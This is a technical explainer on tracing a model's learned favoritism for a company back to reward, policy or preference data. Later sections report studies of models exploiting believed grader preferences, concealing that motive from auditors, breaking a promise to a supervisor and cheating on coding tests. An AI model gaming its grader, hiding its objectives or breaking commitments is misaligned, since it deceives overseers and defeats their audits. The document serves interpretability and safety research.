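### A planted word with a known cause

Testing whether attribution finds causes requires a behavior whose cause is already known. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (October 2026) created one and released the experiment's code as BehaviorTrace. The aim was to make a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The procedure was as follows:

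1. Ten SFT examples taught the model the association, so that reinforcement learning would have something to reinforce.
2. The model then trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8 points if they contained QZXBT.
3. The experiment recorded which rollouts received the bonus. These were the ones that an attribution method should find.

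Three runs with different random seeds all learned the behavior. On 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz", the final models wrote QZXBT 100, 40 and 70 percent of the time.

An earlier set of closely matched runs, in which the bonus lasted throughout training, provides evidence that the boosted rollouts caused the behavior. Retraining without them lowered the share of responses containing QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed nothing. The smallest drop is three answers out of 20, but the difference from random removal appeared on all three seeds. On the first seed, the model still wrote QZXBT about 65 percent of the time without the boosted rollouts, because the SFT examples had already taught it the association.

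The experiment then ranked the rollouts from the main runs by several gradient methods. It compressed each gradient by adding every entry, with a random sign, to one of 65,536 totals, which approximately preserves inner products. Precision is the share of correct picks when a method selects as many rollouts as received the bonus. The table gives precision over the whole run and within the trained window, the early steps in which the model received an update.

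| Ranked by | Whole run, seeds 0, 1 and 2 | Trained window, seeds 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of gradient | 0.404, 0.383, 0.421 | 0.473, 0.451, 0.460 |
| TracIn at checkpoints | 0.402, 0.392, 0.413 | 0.472, 0.452, 0.452 |
| Size of gradient alone | 0.422, 0.396, 0.385 | 0.466, 0.465, 0.450 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094, 0.094, 0.086 | 0.472, 0.468, 0.432 |

Over the whole run, the methods reach a precision of about 0.4, against a chance level of about 0.09. But ranking by gradient size does almost as well, and slightly better on two seeds, although it uses no information about QZXBT. GRPO's normalization gives a similar weight in the update to every group whose rewards vary. The bonus made rewards vary within more groups, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients.

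Within the trained window, every method performed about as well as chance. This was nearly inevitable because the experiment recorded only one gradient per step at this stage, so all the rollouts in a step had the same score. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, but they could not identify which rollouts in those steps were responsible. Even a perfect ranking of steps would have achieved a precision of only 0.55 to 0.58.

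The experiment also included a baseline modeled on Hu and Wu's within-round method. Its precision over the whole run was zero on every seed because it examined only a late set of rollouts, from long after the bonus had ended.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

The study computed a gradient for each rollout to distinguish between rollouts within a step. The logs contained no text, so the study generated new groups of responses from a checkpoint saved at step 100. For each method, it measured how often a response containing QZXBT ranked above a response from the same group without the string. A random ranking would score 0.5.

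By step 100, QZXBT appeared in 82 to 93 percent of responses, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by fluency (the average log-probability of their tokens) therefore worked well without any gradients. In one sample from seed 2, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721, and gradient direction 0.669. A preference for Norvik would raise the same problem once nearly every answer recommended it.

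The study then controlled for fluency and used a more careful target, the difference between the gradient of a sentence containing QZXBT and that of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. The direction of the gradient now scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, and its size scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. So size seemed to work on the first seed, direction on the second, and both on the third. But on a new sample of responses from the second seed's checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the three seeds met the standard for success set in advance.

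This test was also easier than the investigator's real task. It only required identifying the responses that contained QZXBT, which a text search can do perfectly. Finding which of many similar responses most influenced later behavior would be harder.

One signal did appear on all three seeds when the study computed gradients for the QZXBT tokens alone and compared them with a target built from places where QZXBT occurred in the model's own responses. The cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. With an artificial target that put QZXBT at the start of the reply, they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. The signal seems to get lost when one gradient covers the whole response, because QZXBT makes up so little of the text. Scoring only the passage that recommends Norvik may therefore work better than scoring the entire answer.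 But the planted word uses the same embedding weights whenever it appears, and a preference expressed through tone or selective facts might leave no comparable signal.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* turns these results into a checklist for anyone who claims to have traced a behavior to particular rollouts:

- Rank the rollouts by gradient size alone, and show that the method does better.
- Calculate the best score that any method could achieve before deciding what counts as success.
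- Confirm that the compressed gradients cover the weights and tokens involved in the behavior. An early version of the experiment kept only the first 65,536 weights and missed the planted word entirely.
- Build the target from contexts in which the behavior actually occurs.
- Compare the method with a fluency baseline, and control for fluency.
- Repeat the analysis with several training seeds and several samples of responses.

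The evidence behind the checklist comes from only one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. The rollout-level tests used a single checkpoint step and one attribution method, so TracIn might score rollouts better. The problem with gradient size depends partly on GRPO's normalization and may differ under PPO. Still, the planted word should have been an easy case, because its cause was unusually concentrated.

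### Why a biased reward is harder to trace

A biased reward has very little effect on most individual rollouts, so the bias shows up only in the average over many. Suppose naming Norvik adds 0.1 to an answer's score, while other differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.5. If few answers name Norvik, about 42 percent of those that do still score below average. Training on those answers pushes the policy away from naming Norvik, while training on the other 58 percent pushes it toward doing so.

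Even a rollout with a large positive score may make almost no lasting difference, because later batches contain new Norvik answers that earn the same bonus. In the two-weight policy, one batch of eight raises u by 0.075 when Norvik's share is 25 percent, and each Norvik rollout contributes 0.028 to that increase. Removing one of these rollouts, with the other advantages unchanged, puts the policy about 0.4 of an update behind, and on average it stays that far behind. If training ends when 99 percent of answers recommend Norvik, the missing rollout lowers the final share by about 0.0015 percentage points.

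The rollout's score of 0.169 accurately describes its own update but doesn't reliably predict what would have happened without the rollout, because the policy can sample a replacement. Pruthi and colleagues noticed a related problem in fixed datasets, where deleting one of several near-identical examples may have no effect even though the examples matter together.

Deleting more rollouts doesn't solve the problem if the reward stays the same. If the investigator removes every Norvik answer from the first hundred updates and then trains normally, the preference mostly develops a hundred updates later. The retraining test with QZXBT worked because it removed all the boosted rollouts, leaving nothing for the bonus to reinforce. With an ordinary reward bias, nobody has a list of boosted rollouts. The nearest equivalent is every rollout the bias affected, including answers that lost to Norvik,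 and removing them all would also remove much of what the policy learned about cars. Blank and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to filter sycophancy out of preference data.

The replacement behavior may not resemble the one the investigator removed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalized the one form of cheating their monitor could detect, and the model learned another form that the same reward favored.

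### What the scores can still narrow down

Although individual scores are unreliable, their sums may help an investigator decide where to look. If the bias adds 0.1 to the average advantage of Norvik answers and other differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 independent Norvik rollouts has a standard error of 0.005. The investigator can add up the scores for each environment, reward term or training period and compare the totals.

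Those totals need the same controls as scores for single rollouts. If a shopping environment accounts for 70 percent of the total push toward Norvik but only 20 percent of the total gradient size, there is good reason to examine its grader and search tool. If it accounts for 70 percent of both, the result may show only that most of the learning happened there. A second control is to repeat the calculation for Halden. An environment that pushes just as strongly toward Halden probably teaches the policy to recommend cars in general.

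The QZXBT results suggest that scores can also point to a period of training, since the methods identified the steps in which the model learned. However, gradient size identified those steps equally well, and testing saved checkpoints for the preference is a more direct way to date it. Scores are most useful for deciding which environments to examine within the period when the preference grew.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) adapts TracIn to score training prompts instead of single rollouts. A prompt remains in the dataset when the policy changes, so the investigator can remove it and retrain. If the investigator removes a rollout instead, the policy can still generate a similar one. But if thousands of other prompts go to the same biased grader, removing one prompt will have little effect.

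The computation is practical for small models. Shu and colleagues needed about 0.12 seconds to score each rollout, or roughly 33 hours for a million. A text search takes far less computation, and it would usually find the relevant rollouts faster for a preference as visible as naming a carmaker.

Gradients would be worth the extra compute mainly when the cause doesn't resemble the behavior. Suppose an environment about cameras rewards decisive answers, and becoming more decisive makes the policy recommend Norvik more often when users ask about cars. None of the camera rollouts mentions Norvik, so neither a text search nor a comparison of their rewards would connect them to the favoritism. Their gradients might, if the weights that make answers decisive also affect the choice of carmaker. The QZXBT experiments cannot show whether this would work, because every boosted rollout contained the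 planted word.

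## Favoritism that appears when no reward component looks biased

An investigator can test every reward component by swapping names, find no gap in scores, and still see the preference grow during training. This happens if the policy's best answers tend to favor Norvik. It can also happen if a faint signal runs through a whole preference dataset, or if the model acts on beliefs about what graders like. Most of the experiments concern planted words, sycophancy and coding style, though a few involve brands, politicians and countries.

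### When the policy writes its best answers about one company

As the persona grader example showed, Norvik answers can outscore others just because more of them are thorough. This could happen if specialists wrote the SFT examples about Norvik and hurried contractors wrote the ones about other carmakers.

*Alignment Tampering* deliberately linked quality to a word in this way by fine-tuning a Qwen model on helpful, safe answers that kept mentioning "AI" and on poor, often harmful answers that never did. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a preference pair. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself. Given two otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. Yet only the chosen answer contained the word in 41.2 percent of the preference pairs, while only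 the rejected answer did in 0.12 percent. Human annotators who followed the same instructions produced a similar imbalance, 36.1 percent to 1.3 percent.

Training on these preferences raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4 to 100 percent with both PPO and DPO. Best-of-N raised it from 20 to 60 percent at N = 16. In policies prepared the same way for brands, best-of-N also increased promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

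The reward model trained on these preferences failed the swap test described earlier, while the four outside reward models passed it. But best-of-N selection with any of those four made the word "AI" more common. The table shows how much higher each one scored answers with the word than answers without it.

| Outside reward model | Matched pairs | The policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward | −4.52 | +31.06 |
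| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |

The reward models use different scales, so only the signs are comparable between rows. The sign flips in every row. The small penalty for the word could not offset the much larger bonus an answer received for being one of the policy's good ones.

The investigator should look for this change of sign. If Norvik rollouts outscore other rollouts for the same prompts, but swapping the names leaves the scores unchanged or lowers them, the investigator should check whether the Norvik rollouts are better in some other way. In the study, when a policy was trained so that its answers were about equally good with and without "AI", best-of-N no longer made the word more common. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better, the word's share still rose from 11.0 to 33.2 percent.

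### How far quality alone can carry a preference

A simple model shows how strong the link has to be. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and good ones score δ more whichever carmaker they recommend. Let g be the share of Norvik answers that are good and h the share of other answers that are good. By the formula of Shapira and colleagues, training multiplies the odds of a Norvik answer by

(g · exp(δ/β) + 1 − g) / (h · exp(δ/β) + 1 − h)

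When δ is much larger than β, this approaches g/h. If 80 percent of Norvik answers and 40 percent of the others are good, the odds can at most double, which takes Norvik from 2 percent to 3.9 percent. If only 0.4 percent of the other answers are good, the odds can rise 200-fold, which takes Norvik to 80 percent. This happens because the policy stops writing bad answers, and about four out of five of its good ones recommend Norvik.

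A mild difference in quality therefore has a limited effect at the ideal end point, as long as the policy can already write good answers about rivals. The limit is weaker when quality varies by degrees, because a few outstanding Norvik answers can dominate. The planted policy in *Alignment Tampering* was an extreme case because its training examples included no good answers without the word. *Alignment Tampering* describes whether such links arise in ordinary training as an open question, but cites earlier work in which reward models trained on truthfulness data showed political bias.

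### Is the source the reward or the policy?

*Alignment Tampering* also trained ordinary policies in which the word "AI" had no link to quality. Together, the experiments compare two kinds of policy and two kinds of reward. The percentages are the shares of answers containing "AI".

| | Reward model trained on the skewed preferences | Outside reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy whose better answers contain "AI" | Rises from 20% to 60% (best-of-N) | Rises with all four reward models (best-of-N) |
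| Ordinary policies | Rises from 10.0% to 21.4% and from 11.0% to 15.0% (PPO) | Falls from 15.6% to 13.4% and from 17.6% to 14.8% (best-of-N) |

Either a skewed reward or a skewed policy was enough to amplify the word. When neither was skewed, the word became slightly rarer. The effect sizes are not comparable across the table because the training methods and models differ.

For the skewed policy with an outside reward model, what counts as the source of the favoritism depends on which component the investigator imagines changing. The increase would not have happened if the reward had ignored quality, or if the policy had written equally good answers without the word. Both are therefore causes, but the reward was doing what its developers wanted, so it makes more sense to repair the policy. In the Norvik case, that means tracing the difference in quality back to the SFT examples and improving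 the ones about other carmakers.

With the ordinary policies, the favoritism comes from the skewed reward model, which learned its bias from answers that a different policy had written. A preference dataset can therefore carry a habit from an old model to a new one, and it may not take many skewed pairs. In the study, mixing 5 percent skewed pairs into an ordinary dataset was enough for best-of-N to amplify the word about as much as it did with the fully skewed dataset.

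The study tried three ways of training the reward model to resist misleading features, but none separated the word from quality. With one, the word still appeared in 100 percent of answers. The other two held it to 59 and 67 percent, but the answers also improved much less. Collecting new preferences from the trained policy and repeating the process suppressed the word by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

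The study's detector is of limited use for finding such links. It samples 512 answers to a prompt and checks whether they form two clusters, one of which earns higher rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the planted policy and two for an ordinary one. The false positive rate of 56 percent is the share of flagged prompts, 28 of 50, that did not contain "can you", the study's trigger phrase. "Can you" was still the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts. An investigator who already suspects Norvik can divide the answers by name instead of by cluster.

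### A signal spread through the whole dataset

OLMo 3 7B's rate of abandoning correct answers rose from 12 to 32 percent during DPO and stayed about the same in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. Blank and colleagues searched the preference data for examples that could have taught this behavior and found none. Only 4 percent of the pairs came from conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and none of those showed the model giving up a correct answer.

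The data did not favor agreement in general either. According to a judge model, 5.9 percent of chosen responses and 6.4 percent of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. In pairs where only one response accepted a false claim, that response was the chosen one 10.6 percent of the time. An auditor who read these labels would conclude that the dataset discourages sycophancy.

The effect depended on which models had written the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, wrote the rejected one. Developers build data this way because a policy can learn from the difference in quality between a strong model's responses and a weak model's. But Qwen3-32B also gave way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B on the test questions. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on the full dataset. Training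 on another large part of the dataset, in which GPT-4.1 chose between responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half of the full dataset's effect.

A short calculation shows why the writers matter. Let C be the model that writes every chosen response and R the model that writes every rejected one. Given two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, the probability that C wrote the first and R the second is

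p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) / (p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) · p_R(y₁))

Dividing the top and bottom by p_R(y₁) · p_R(y₂) turns this into the Bradley-Terry rule with the reward

r(x, y) = ln(p_C(y | x) / p_R(y | x))

So the labels reward a response for being more typical of C than of R, in every way the two models differ. They differ in helpfulness, and may also differ in deference to users.

Blank and colleagues therefore compared how often the two writers behaved sycophantically. Their predictor was ln(s_C/s_R), in which s_C is the rate for the model that wrote the chosen responses and s_R is the rate for the other model. Across 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of writers, it explained 76 percent of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy (R² = 0.76). With Qwen3-32B as the chosen writer and Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected one, the trained model's sycophancy rate was 35 percent.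 Training on the same text with the labels reversed gave a rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 12 percent before training.

The reversal is strong evidence that the direction of the labels caused the change. The correlation is harder to interpret. Larger models tended to be more sycophantic, and both writers in a pair came from the same family, so the predictor also tracks the difference in their size. Another trait that grows with size might explain part of the effect. The predictor is also approximate, because the formula describes responses in the training data, while the rates were measured on separate test questions.

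Most of the increase in sycophancy came from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Six other training methods that use this contrast produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while SFT on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase. Tülu 3's sycophancy also more than doubled when Blank and colleagues used the same two Qwen models to rewrite its preference data, although its original preference training had slightly reduced sycophancy.

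For Norvik, the corresponding check is to run matched pairs on the models that wrote the preference data. If several models wrote the chosen responses, the investigator weights the rate at which each model recommends Norvik by the number of chosen responses it wrote. Suppose one model wrote 60,000 of them and recommends Norvik 15 percent of the time, while another wrote 40,000 and recommends it 7.5 percent of the time. Their weighted rate is 12 percent. If the rate for the models that wrote the rejected responses is 4 percent, the ratio of the chosen rate to the rejected rate is 3, and training on the dataset may produce a preference for Norvik even if few of its prompts concern cars. A ratio near 1 would count against this explanation.

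### Why filtering worked for one behavior and failed for another

Filtering had succeeded before on a different behavior. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Their method compares a model's internal activity on different responses:

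1. Find prompts that the checkpoints before and after DPO answer differently. Run both answers through the earlier checkpoint, subtract its average activity on the old answer from its average activity on the new one, and average these differences over the prompts. The result is a direction that represents the change in behavior.
2. For each training pair, subtract the activity on the rejected response from the activity on the chosen response.
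3. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the direction of the behavior.

When Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeated DPO, harmful compliance fell by 63 percent. Switching the labels on those pairs instead reduced it by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Ranking the full dataset took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for a gradient-based method that was less effective. The approach is related to influence functions, and *Concept Influence* (2026) proves that simple methods of this type are first-order approximations of its own influence-based method.

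Blank and colleagues applied the same ranking to sycophancy in OLMo 3. They removed up to 60,000 pairs, and sycophancy did not fall.

The difference most likely arose because the harmful behavior was visible in the data. In the pairs that Goodfire ranked highest, the chosen response complied with an offensive request and the rejected one refused, so removing those pairs removed the examples of compliance. OLMo 3's data contained no comparable examples of a model giving in. A random sample of 75,000 pairs produced the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70 percent of the dataset at random and still get the same sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also used another scoring method to select the 25,000 pairs predicted to teach the most sycophancy. With OLMo 3's usual training settings, these pairs taught no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones.

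Knowing the writers' identities helped in both cases. Xiao and Aranguri got their largest reduction, 84 percent, by dropping the data from four of the 20 models that wrote responses. If filtering individual pairs fails, the investigator should group the pairs by writer before ruling out the dataset as the cause.

Another approach is to describe the hidden signal in words. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started from preference pairs that looked unrelated to sycophancy but that other researchers' method had selected for their tendency to teach it. Its text optimization method recovered prompts describing sycophancy from these pairs, using random preference pairs as a control. It did the same for a dataset selected to teach misaligned behavior. A recovered prompt about loving Norvik would be a valuable clue. But deliberate selection probably concentrates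 the signal, so a naturally occurring preference may be harder to recover.

### Does this carry over to named entities and online training?

Favoritism toward a named entity can also spread through neutral-looking text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to favor a person, country or religion, had it answer ordinary requests, and removed every answer that seemed to refer to the favored entity. They used the remaining answers for SFT. Three models trained on the Ronald Reagan data showed the favoritism in 6, 74 and 96 percent of their answers to questions about their favorites, compared with zero after training on clean data. In the main experiments, which also covered the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Stalin, no defense applied to the data consistently stopped the transfer. The defenses included paraphrasing every answer and giving a filtering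 model a full explanation of what to look for.

If a checkpoint favors Norvik and developers reuse its outputs in SFT, deleting every answer that mentions Norvik may not keep the new model from learning the same favoritism.

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to a biased grader. A neutral Qwen model wrote number sequences, and a second copy of it, instructed to love cats, judged which sequences were better. Training the first model on these labels with DPO raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the labels lowered it by 7.9 points. The effect was weaker for pandas. A swap test cannot be run on this data because number sequences contain no name to swap.

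In that experiment, however, Magistrali and colleagues preferred the sequence whose probability rose most when they added the instruction to love cats, so the judge did not grade quality. They explored ordinary graders, which give a score or a verdict, only in preliminary tests.

All of these studies trained on fixed data, so they are evidence about online reinforcement learning only by analogy. GRPO compares eight rollouts from the same policy, so there is no strong writer to imitate or weak writer to avoid. The signal could still enter through a reward model. One trained on OLMo 3's pairs would tend to learn the reward ln(p_C/p_R) and might then reinforce any rollout that resembles Qwen3-32B's writing. This is plausible because Fein and colleagues found that rewards depend slightly on how typical a response is of a particular language model. Blank and colleagues did not train a policy against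 such a reward model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Acting on beliefs about what graders like

A model can also favor an entity because it has learned to do whatever it believes graders reward, even if the actual reward doesn't favor that entity.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model that behaves this way in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first trained a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and papers describing 52 supposed reward-model errors, such as a bonus for chocolate in recipes, which also appeared in Kocher and colleagues' test. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to teach the model to exploit 47 of the errors. They excluded from the SFT data any conversation in which one of the other five could apply, and the reward in reinforcement learning neither encouraged nor discouraged exploiting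 those five.

The finished model also exploited the five held-out errors. For example, the invented documents said that reward models give higher scores to poems with a final stanza about the poem itself. The model began writing such stanzas, although no training example had shown one and no reward had favored one. When a news article in the prompt described new errors, the model exploited them more often than it catered to the reported tastes of other groups, such as mathematicians. These behaviors were much rarer when Marks and colleagues left out the invented documents but kept the rest of the training.

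Most of the methods described so far would fail on the poems. Swapping endings would show no difference in reward. The logs would contain no rewarded rollouts to compare, and a filter for poems would have nothing to remove. The behavior depended on both the documents, which supplied the belief, and the rewards for other errors, which taught the model to act on such beliefs.

A preference for Norvik could arise in the same way. If the pretraining text includes articles saying that AI graders favor Norvik, and unrelated environments train the model to match its grader's preferences, it may start recommending Norvik even if doing so never earned extra reward. xAI's explanation of Grok 4's searches is similar in that the model could identify who had built it and acted on what that company might want. But xAI does not mention graders, and there is no public evidence that beliefs about them played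 a part.

The documents are the first thing to look for. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find out why their model behaved oddly. Three teams had the training data and succeeded, even though the invented documents made up only 0.01 percent of the pretraining sample they received. One researcher needed 90 minutes. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed after more than 70 hours of combined work. The search may be harder in practice, because these documents stated the false beliefs outright. Marks and colleagues note that their techniques may work less well when a behavior comes from more diffuse influences.

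Asking the model about its motive is unreliable. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a Llama model. Automated questioning often got the model to mention the supposed errors of reward models before they trained it to conceal its motive, but almost never afterward. Its internal activity was more revealing. One feature became active both when the model exploited various errors and when it read the documents describing them, although the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text.

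### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a test for this tendency. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure this, they change those beliefs by training the model on invented documents.

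Changing one belief is not enough. If a model reads that graders like a certain coding style and then adopts it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style after reading that European law required it, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. So Højmark and colleagues put the grader in conflict with another party. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

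gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied the test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average, the checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less. In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. With the roles reversed, it broke the promise 9 percent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the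 figures were 40 and 24 percent. Believing that the grader, rather than the leadership, favored finishing the task multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one.

Models trained to cheat on coding tests also sided with the grader more than the original models did. The average gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open OpenAI model and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. To check their test, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader.

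Nobody has used the test on favoritism toward a company, but it would be easy to adapt. One copy of the model would read that graders prefer recommendations of Norvik while users prefer Halden, and the other copy would read the reverse. The table shows how often three imaginary models might recommend Norvik.

| What drives the recommendations | Graders prefer Norvik, users prefer Halden | Graders prefer Halden, users prefer Norvik | Gap |
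|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit of recommending Norvik | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Beliefs about graders | 85% | 15% | +70 points |
| Beliefs about users | 15% | 85% | −70 points |

A large positive gap would show that the model's beliefs about graders can lead it to favor a carmaker. To show that such a belief produced the original preference, the investigator would also need evidence that the unmodified model already believed graders favor Norvik, such as documents in its training data.

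A gap near zero is harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the test worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to apply the new beliefs in complex tasks even when they could state them correctly. The investigator should therefore confirm that the documents can change the model's recommendations before concluding that beliefs about graders did not contribute. Comparing checkpoints is safer than relying on one result, because a flaw in the documents that makes one party more persuasive would affect every checkpoint. If the gap grows during the part of training when the preference for Norvik appeared, beliefs about graders become a more likely cause.

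## Confirming the source by changing the reward and retraining

The methods so far examine a finished training run, and any of them can identify a reward that had no effect. A reward model may favor Norvik in every swap test without having taught the policy to do the same, for instance because the policy almost never named Norvik during training. To find out whether a reward caused the preference, the investigator has to change the reward, retrain the policy, and see whether the preference changes too.

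### From rescoring to a full rerun

The version that takes the least compute involves no training. The investigator removes the suspected term from the stored rollouts' scores and recomputes the advantages. Comparing the rewards alone isn't enough, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four rollouts recommends Norvik, gets 0.20 extra from the persona grader and 0.01 extra from the accuracy check, and otherwise ties with the rest, its advantage is 1.73. Without the persona term, it leads by only 0.01, but the division brings its advantage back to 1.73, so removing the term would not have changed the advantages in that group.

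Rescoring shows whether a term pushed the policy toward Norvik on the logged rollouts. It can't show how the policy would have behaved if trained without that term, because a policy trained on different rewards would have generated different rollouts.

If the investigator suspects the judge model, they can have a second judge grade the same responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this every 20 training steps and checked whether the two judges' scores drifted apart, since a constant gap could just mean that one judge is harsher. If the original judge overrates Norvik answers, the gap should widen as those answers become more common. This test would miss a preference that both judges share.

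A short continuation of training ranks next in the compute it requires. The investigator copies a checkpoint from the period when the preference was growing, then trains one copy with the original reward and another with a corrected one. If the preference keeps growing only under the original reward, that reward was sustaining it. This test gives little evidence about how the preference began.

Continuing training from the finished model is less informative, because a corrected reward may not remove an established habit. If the new reward scores all carmakers equally, only the KL penalty pushes the policy away from the habit. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted certain wrong answers, and switched to a correct grader at regular intervals. In most cases the models kept the habit that the faulty grader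 rewarded and learned to combine it with correct work. This is only a partial parallel, because the faulty grader was still rewarding the habit between switches.

Dropping one environment and repeating the stage tests whether the preference depended on that environment. It doesn't show whether the environment's questions, search tool or grader was responsible, and the policy also loses whatever else the environment taught. If the preference survives, the environment may still have contributed, because the persona grader favored Norvik in three environments and the remaining two might have been enough to teach the preference. Keeping the environment and correcting only its grader takes about as much work and gives a clearer answer.

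The most convincing test is to rerun the whole training stage from the checkpoint just before it, several times with the original reward and several times with the corrected one, keeping everything else the same. If the preference doesn't reappear with the original reward, its absence from the corrected runs isn't evidence that the reward caused it. If it appears only with the original reward, the investigator can conclude that this reward caused it, given that starting policy. The investigator could also do a further set of runs with the bias reversed so that the reward favors Halden, much as Blank and colleagues reversed preference labels.

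Even when a reward has a known flaw, retraining with a better reward is needed to check whether the flaw affected the model. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 programming tasks whose original tests accept some wrong programs, and compared them with runs that used the same tasks, seeds and compute but many more tests. In the main model, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. After 400 steps, the two sets of runs differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training didn't increase their share. Right and wrong programs that passed the tests earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favor the wrong ones when a group of programs contained both.

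### When the reward and the starting policy both matter

Suppose the investigator suspects the reward but thinks the SFT data may also have given the policy a habit of naming Norvik. Pairing the original or changed reward with the original or changed SFT data gives four kinds of run. The table shows two invented sets of results, as the share of answers that recommend Norvik after training.

| Starting policy | Reward | Results if only the reward matters | Results if the two interact |
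|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 3% | 2% |
| Biased | Clean | 3% | 10% |
| Clean | Biased | 60% | 6% |
| Biased | Biased | 60% | 70% |

If only the reward matters, the biased reward adds 57 points whichever policy training starts from. Its main effect, the average over the two starting policies, is then also 57 points, and the investigator can fairly call the reward the source of the favoritism.

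In an example where the reward and the policy interact, the biased reward adds 4 points for the clean policy and 60 for the biased one. The reward's main effect is the average of these, 32 points, which is far from its effect on either policy. The interaction is the difference between them, 56 points.

The rise from 2 to 70 percent then can't be divided between the reward and the starting policy. Correcting the reward lowers the share from 70 to 10 percent, so the reward seems responsible for 60 of the 68 points. Correcting the starting policy lowers it from 70 to 6 percent, so the policy seems responsible for 64. These add up to 124 points because they count the same 56 points twice. The biased reward alone adds only 4 points and the biased policy alone only 8, while the other 56 appear only when both are present. The preference has no single source, but either correction would mostly remove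 it, so the developer can choose the one that does less damage elsewhere.

Some interactions appear only when effects are measured in percentage points. Under the exponential formula, a fixed reward gap multiplies the odds by the same factor from any starting point. A factor of 7.4 takes one policy from 2 to 13 percent and another from 10 to 45 percent, which looks like an interaction of 24 points even though the odds rose by the same factor in both. In the table, the biased reward multiplies the odds by about 3 for the clean policy and by 21 for the biased one, so the interaction there appears in both percentage points and odds.

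In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a two-by-two experiment that varied the checkpoint being trained and the source of its training answers, but not the reward. They took one checkpoint of OLMo 2 from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, and had each answer mathematics problems. They gave the answers random rewards, then trained each checkpoint on each set of answers, with 16 runs per combination. Training on the earlier checkpoint's answers raised accuracy by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. Training on the later checkpoint's answers raised it by 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.

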